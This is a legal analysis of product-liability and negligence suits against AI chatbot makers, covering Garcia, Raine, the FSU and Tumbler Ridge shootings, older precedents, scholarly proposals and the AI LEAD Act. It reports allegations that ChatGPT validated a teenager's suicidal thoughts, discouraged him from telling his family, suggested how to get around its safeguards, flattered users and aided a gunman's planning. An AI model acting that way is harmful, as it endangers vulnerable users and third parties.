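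Goldman worries that any company that supplies a language model to other businesses could now be strictly liable for the products they build on it. That seems to go further than the order, which depended on an unusually close relationship between Google and the startup. The founders had left Google to start the company, and Google later rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Goldman's narrower criticism is stronger, that Google's internal concerns dated from before the spin-out and that evidence of later safety work might have shown that Google did not know of any defect in the finished app.

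Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so the case never went to trial, and no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and her order does not bind other judges.

### Misuse as a defence in Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), they allege that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

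The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes design and warning claims, each in both strict liability and negligence. The parents say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged and could have made it end conversations about self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content. California law helps them on the design claims because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

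OpenAI answered on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It added that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. Unlike the defendants in *Garcia*, OpenAI also explicitly raised misuse, attributing any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

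Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." He also accused the company of rushing GPT-4o to market without full testing, and of twice changing the model's guidelines so that it would keep talking to users about self-harm.

### What the terms of use can prove

The word "unforeseeable" is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI banned the use in question and a company can hardly ban a use it hasn't thought of. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that companies routinely ban remote possibilities out of caution, so a ban doesn't prove that they expected anyone to break it. That reply is less convincing because conversations about suicide are common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent,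 which is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam's death, so it doesn't show what the company knew before he died. But it is hard to see how such common behaviour could count as "highly extraordinary", as California's misuse defence requires.

The terms could still matter to the warning claim, though probably not much. Like the messages on McGee's screen, a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is closer to an instruction than a warning, because a teenager or parent couldn't learn from it that the chatbot might encourage self-harm. The referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI, because Adam saw them during the conversations. The family can respond that, if the software detected the danger more than 100 times, it should have done something other than continue the conversations.

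OpenAI's better argument is that Adam deliberately got around the safeguards, much as a factory worker might remove the guard from a machine. A jury might assign him some of the fault for that. However, the family alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested how to do it, and if so, the ease of getting around the safeguards is part of the alleged defect. Juries also generally judge a minor's care against that of others of the same age. OpenAI can't easily rely on the terms as a contract either, because minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia sought to do on her son's behalf.

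Causation may be the hardest issue for the family. If Adam was already at serious risk before he used ChatGPT, OpenAI can argue that he might have died anyway, much as Tesla argued that McGee might have dropped his phone in any car. The parents have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial cause of his death, but it need not have been the only one.

Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made an exception when the defendant's negligence had produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, and a broader one when the defendant had meant to cause serious distress. The traditional rule makes less sense when a company is accused of failing to protect visibly suicidal users, since suicide is then the risk it should have guarded against.

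### A suicide attempt in a Ford

The closest older precedent for OpenAI is *Daniell v. Ford Motor Company* (1984). Connie Daniell climbed into the boot of a 1973 Ford, intending to kill herself, and was trapped there for nine days. She survived and sued Ford because the boot had no inside release or warning that it lacked one. A federal court in New Mexico ruled for Ford without a trial. It held that using a car boot to attempt suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law, so Ford had no duty to design or warn against it. The court also found that the danger was obvious and that Daniell had known what she was doing.

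This was a reasonable prediction about Ford's customers. A boot is for luggage, and the court noted that its shape makes it hard for an adult to get in and close the lid. As in *Raine*, the plaintiff blamed a company for failing to interrupt a deliberate act. But Ford had no way of knowing what Daniell was doing, whereas Adam allegedly told ChatGPT about his intentions repeatedly. Conversation is also ChatGPT's intended use. And the danger of a locked boot is obvious, but a 16-year-old might well not realise that a chatbot could deepen his despair.

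The *Daniell* court described the use narrowly, as the lower court in *Moran* had done. It might have reached a different answer if it had asked whether Ford should have expected someone to get trapped in a trunk, because children sometimes climb in while playing. An inside release would have let both the children and Daniell get out. Federal safety rules have required one in new cars since 2001.

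### The Section 230 defence

OpenAI also relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", which is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. But OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies, and the law counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. OpenAI could argue that the replies come from users' prompts and from other people's writing in the training data, but the model does far more than pass that material on.

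Even a successful argument on that point might not defeat the design claims. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. They said it encouraged reckless driving, which is another foreseeable misuse. The federal appeals court that decided *Winter* held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were complaining about the product's design rather than anything its users had published. The distinction that Goldman dislikes may therefore help the Raines against both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

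### Proceeding No. 5431 and the state suits

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) placed *Raine* and similar California cases in a single proceeding, No. 5431. The proceeding began with twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists OpenAI and Microsoft as defendants.

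By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits. According to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a central question in them is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and OpenAI argues that it is a service. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on that question or on misuse, or to have set a date for the first trial.

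The plaintiffs who allege psychological harm without physical injury may face a further obstacle. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a New York federal decision that dismissed claims of addiction to online platforms because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. The decision doesn't bind a California court, and it wouldn't affect claims over a death.

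In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal wrongful death suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, in favour of parallel litigation in the state courts. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case. Different courts could therefore rule differently on the same defences.

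In October 2026, four more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and a proposed federal class action challenged the company's use of children's data. Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, an accusation that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

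## AI used to harm other people, and how far a developer's duty should reach

### When somebody else commits the crime

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were using the chatbots that their families blame for their deaths. When a user attacks someone else, the victim may never have used the chatbot. The company can't accuse such a victim of misusing it, but the claim is harder to win because the user's deliberate crime is the more immediate cause of the injury.

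Courts first ask whether the company owed the victim a duty of care. American law generally imposes no duty to control another adult's behaviour, except in special relationships such as a jailer's with a prisoner. Even if there was a duty, the crime may be a superseding cause, which would relieve the company of liability. But under Section 449 of the Restatement (Second), the crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can still be liable for a burglary.

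A company that loses on both points may not get the kind of reduction Tesla got for its driver's fault. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let negligent businesses shift part of the blame to a gunman who had shot a customer in their car park. The legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023, but apparently not for product makers.

### Fertiliser and guns

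In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the companies they believed had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It held that the bombing was unforeseeable as a matter of law and a superseding cause, because it thought very few people would be able and willing to carry out such an attack. The design claim failed under Oklahoma's consumer-expectations test because the ordinary consumers of fertiliser are farmers, and this fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. The court also found no duty to warn suppliers about criminal misuse.

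*Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) arose from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The Port Authority, which owned the building, argued that fertiliser companies could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. The Third Circuit held that the companies had no duty to prevent the attack, that terrorists had transformed a product that was safe when sold, and that the bombing was a superseding cause.

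Calling either attack unforeseeable is a stretch, because a fertiliser bomb had killed a researcher at the University of Wisconsin in 1970 and terrorists had used similar bombs in Europe. The courts' stronger argument was that such attacks were extremely rare compared with the ordinary use of fertiliser, and that the makers could not tell which buyers were dangerous.

Manufacturers do not always owe a duty to victims, even when the harm is as common as shootings. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had oversupplied states with weak gun laws, knowing that traffickers would take the guns to New York. A federal jury had found three manufacturers partly liable for one shooting. New York's highest court, answering questions from the federal appeals court, held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty because "foreseeability,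 alone, does not define duty". The pool of possible plaintiffs was very large, and each gun had passed through distributors, shops and often illegal sellers. The court wanted better evidence that the manufacturers were a direct link in the chain and could realistically have prevented the shootings.

Congress went further in 2005 and barred most suits against gun companies over criminal misuse, a protection AI developers don't have. The law makes an exception for defective guns but treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole cause of the harm.

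### The Speed Filter

In September 2015, Christal McGee hit Wentworth Maynard's car from behind at 107 miles per hour while using Snapchat's Speed Filter, the same feature as in *Lemmon v. Snap*. She had allegedly just told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 and post it. Maynard and his wife sued Snap for negligent design. A Georgia appeals court ruled that a manufacturer's design duty never extends to a third party's intentional, wrongful misuse.

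The Georgia Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2022. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, Justice Colvin held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to choose a design that reduces reasonably foreseeable risks, no matter who uses the product or how badly they use it. Intentional misuse can make a risk unforeseeable, make it reasonable to ignore the risk, or count as the sole proximate cause, but it doesn't automatically remove the duty. Because the court was reviewing a motion to dismiss, it decided only that the Maynards could try to prove their case, which they had pleaded in negligence alone.

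Snap warned that Georgia would become an outlier, relying mainly on *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a California court rejected a claim that Apple should have stopped drivers from using the FaceTime video app. Colvin replied that nothing Apple did had induced anyone to drive recklessly, whereas the Maynards alleged that Snap knew users were treating 100 miles per hour as a game and had designed its products to encourage them. The court also distinguished the duty to design a product carefully, which was all the Maynards' claim required, from a duty to control its users.

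This is a sensible way to reconcile *Maynard* with the cases on fertiliser and guns. Snap allegedly knew about a particular kind of accident, could have removed or restricted one feature, and had given drivers a reason to speed. The fertiliser companies had done nothing to encourage bombings. In *Hamilton*, the trial judge had dismissed the design claims, so the plaintiffs challenged how the companies sold guns rather than proposing safer ones.

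Snap also kept more control over its product than a fertiliser company, which loses control of a bag once it sells it. Colvin noted that Snap kept sending updates to users' phones, so it may have continued designing the filter after learning how people used it. The judge also counted Snap's warning not to "Snap and drive" as a reason to think that the company foresaw the danger. That reasoning supports the same argument about OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm.

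### The Florida State University suit

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded several other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Ikner, a student at the university, had pleaded not guilty to murder. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he talked to ChatGPT for months, that the chatbot reinforced his delusions and gave him practical help, and that anyone reading the conversations together would have realised he was planning an attack.

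OpenAI denied wrongdoing, saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). This is a serious argument about causation, since Ikner could perhaps have found the same facts with a search engine. A chatbot that refused every question that might help a criminal would also be useless to hunters and novelists. But OpenAI's response doesn't address Joshi's claim that the danger lay in the whole series of conversations.

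Joshi's design claim is her best one. She lists safer alternatives, including filters on prompts and answers, training the model to recognise intent, a memory that detects warning signs across conversations, and human review of the most worrying cases. She argues that ChatGPT fails both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test. The first failure may be easier for her to prove than it was for the plaintiffs in *Gaines-Tabb*, because ordinary users probably expect a chatbot not to help with a massacre. However, some of her demands are far too broad. For example, she faults OpenAI for not making it impossible for ChatGPT to malfunction and injure someone, which no manufacturer could do.

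Joshi also alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT "in the manner in which it was intended, but in a malicious manner". This is a clever way to avoid a misuse defence, and it is partly true, since ChatGPT is meant to answer questions. But elsewhere in the *Complaint* she calls the same conduct misuse. She would do better to call it misuse throughout and argue that it was foreseeable.

The failure-to-warn claim looks weak. A warning that ChatGPT might help a murderer would hardly deter one, and Chabba wasn't using ChatGPT. Joshi suggests that bystanders or the police might have intervened if OpenAI had warned the public, but a general warning seems unlikely to have led them to Ikner.

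For the negligence claim, the plaintiff can cite *Garcia*, in which Judge Conway held that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable "zone of risk". But that ruling concerned harm to a user, not to a stranger. In *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, Rinkerman (2026) considers it unclear whether Florida's aggressive approach to chatbots will prove a trend or an outlier.

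Joshi adds a claim for negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed such a claim against a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The question for Joshi is what OpenAI knew, because software that processes a message doesn't obviously give the company the knowledge that a shop assistant gets from seeing a drunk customer.

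In September 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff is probably Joshi, but Law360 calls her only "a woman", and Reese Gourley, an injured survivor, has also sued (DeBois (2026), *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow has since answered OpenAI's free speech defence. The court does not appear to have ruled.

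The nearest precedent on free speech is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of that ruling that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI is very unlikely to concede that, and Joshi mostly alleges carelessness.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to tell the police

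OpenAI may have known much more before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then died by suicide. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after repeated descriptions of gun violence, and that employees had discussed calling the police. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police.

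OpenAI has asked a federal court in California to dismiss these suits too. It denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to act when a patient threatens a particular person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) and depends on a relationship that a chatbot company doesn't clearly have with its users. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company adds that the shooter complained about a newer model, talked of switching to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90 per cent less.

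These figures help OpenAI on causation and on whether its safeguards were reasonable, but not in arguing that violence was unforeseeable, because the software presumably refused the 1,800 requests after detecting a problem with them. *Maynard* also suggests that the plaintiffs can bring an ordinary design claim without proving any duty to call the police.

A made-up example shows why a general duty to report users would be difficult. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning a shooting, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. It would flag 72 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 11,000 for each attacker. Reporting all of them would be intolerable, but refusing to continue a conversation, or having a person read the worst cases, would harm innocent users much less. These figures are for an automatic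 detector, so they don't apply to the Tumbler Ridge case if people at OpenAI had already read the conversations and recommended a report.

Courts will have many chances to decide how far a developer's duty reaches. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge by September. In another suit, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions and helped her plan her husband's murder (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). *Lyons* involves a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), but the April ruling did not address duty.

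### What scholars propose

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argue in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers already face a substantial risk of liability under ordinary tort law, especially if they fall behind the industry's best safety practices. They think developers can be liable even for harm done by malicious users, but stress that nobody knows how courts will apply the old rules and that states may differ. The lawsuits since then support at least their view that the law is uncertain.

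Catherine Sharkey, in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), favours product liability for AI. She draws on the example of medical devices, where regulators approve products and lawsuits reveal dangers missed by the regulators, who then respond. She thinks this framework can handle software that keeps changing. It suits general-purpose chatbots less well, because no American agency approves them for particular uses before release.

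In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi asks whether courts should judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customary practice of competent professionals. In his view, that standard suits essential services whose experts disagree about the right methods, and he doubts that AI is essential yet. He therefore prefers strict liability for now, with a possible move to a fault-based standard as AI becomes part of ordinary life. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, so that move may come sooner than he expected.

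Gabriel Weil's proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the most ambitious. He worries about disasters so large that no company could pay the damages and the courts might not survive to order payment. He would treat developing the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, which would make developers strictly liable. He would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

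Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 million. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a related accident costing $100 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Ordinary damages make the developer consider only the $100,000. To make the developer also consider the $1 million, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

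That would be ten times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit ratio will be constitutional. The probabilities would also be mostly guesswork. Strict liability for dangerous activities might not cover crimes such as the Florida shooting, because the Restatement (Second) extends it to harm triggered by a third person's "innocent, negligent or reckless" conduct and leaves out deliberate acts.

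Dean Ball, by contrast, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to protect developers from tort liability for their customers' misuse. The protection would cover developers who meet the standards of private certifiers, which the government would authorise and supervise. Overdeterrence is a reasonable economic worry, because a developer collects only a small part of the value people get from a model but could have to pay for all the harm criminals do with it, so it may refuse too many legitimate requests. The obvious drawback of Ball's plan is that someone like Joshi could lose her claim even if OpenAI had been careless in a way the certifier missed.

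In 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. It will produce recommendations, called "Principles", rather than a Restatement, because there are still too few decided cases to summarise. Such projects usually take several years.

### Does a general-purpose model make every misuse foreseeable?

A chatbot that can discuss anything can help with almost any crime, and every developer knows this. If that knowledge is enough to make a misuse foreseeable, foreseeability no longer limits liability, and the developer is responsible for whatever its users do. *Moran* raised the same problem of how broadly to describe the misuse, and "someone will misuse ChatGPT" is as broad a description as a court could choose.

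The objection is right about foreseeability but overstates the consequences. After *Hamilton*, a New York court can accept that a crime was foreseeable and still find no duty. In Georgia, a plaintiff has to identify a particular risk. Under either version of the risk-utility test, Joshi would still have to show that the danger outweighed the usefulness of the existing design, and in many states that a reasonable alternative existed. Cases about general-purpose AI will probably depend less on foreseeability and more on the burden of adding the safeguard. Developers have better reason to worry about that, because juries are not especially good at judging such burdens.

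The answer may also depend on how a developer releases its model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can suspend a user's account. A developer that lets people download its model can't stop them from using it this way, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This developer looks more like the fertiliser companies, whose customers transformed the product, although it chose to give up control.

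### Safety tests as evidence

Developers publish reports on what their models can do and how they behave in tests. Plaintiffs can use these reports to show that a company knew about a danger, as Joshi does in her *Complaint*. It quotes OpenAI's own test reports and an evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR said it had too little time and access to reach robust conclusions.

Joshi's evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the models METR had tested, the day before the shooting, so they can't explain months of earlier conversations. She also quotes the company's admission that it was wrong to launch an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, but that version came out on April 25, eight days after the shooting. She criticises OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, but that model was not yet available in ChatGPT.

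A company that doesn't test its product usually can't avoid ordinary damages by pleading ignorance, because liability depends on what the maker should have known as well as what it knew, and courts expect manufacturers to test their products. Joshi also treats missing and hurried tests as negligence, so a company that skipped testing would give her another argument. This partly answers the broader worry that companies which test carefully are worse off because they create a record for their opponents.

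Punitive damages are different, because they often depend on what the company actually knew, as they did in the Tesla case. A rule of evidence generally prevents plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, but the rule doesn't cover tests done before the accident. Some protection for honest testing would be reasonable, perhaps by limiting punitive damages when a company published a problem and took serious steps to fix it. That protection shouldn't extend to a company that found a danger and released the model unchanged.

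### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and allow injured people and attorneys general to sue developers in federal court. A plaintiff claiming defective design would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, but because its design test is close to section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), it would leave most questions about misuse to the courts.

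The bill addresses misuse by "deployers", who operate an AI system that someone else developed. A deployer could be liable as if it were the developer if it caused the harm by substantially changing the system or by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. Developers would get no general immunity when a user commits a crime.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have moved further. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.
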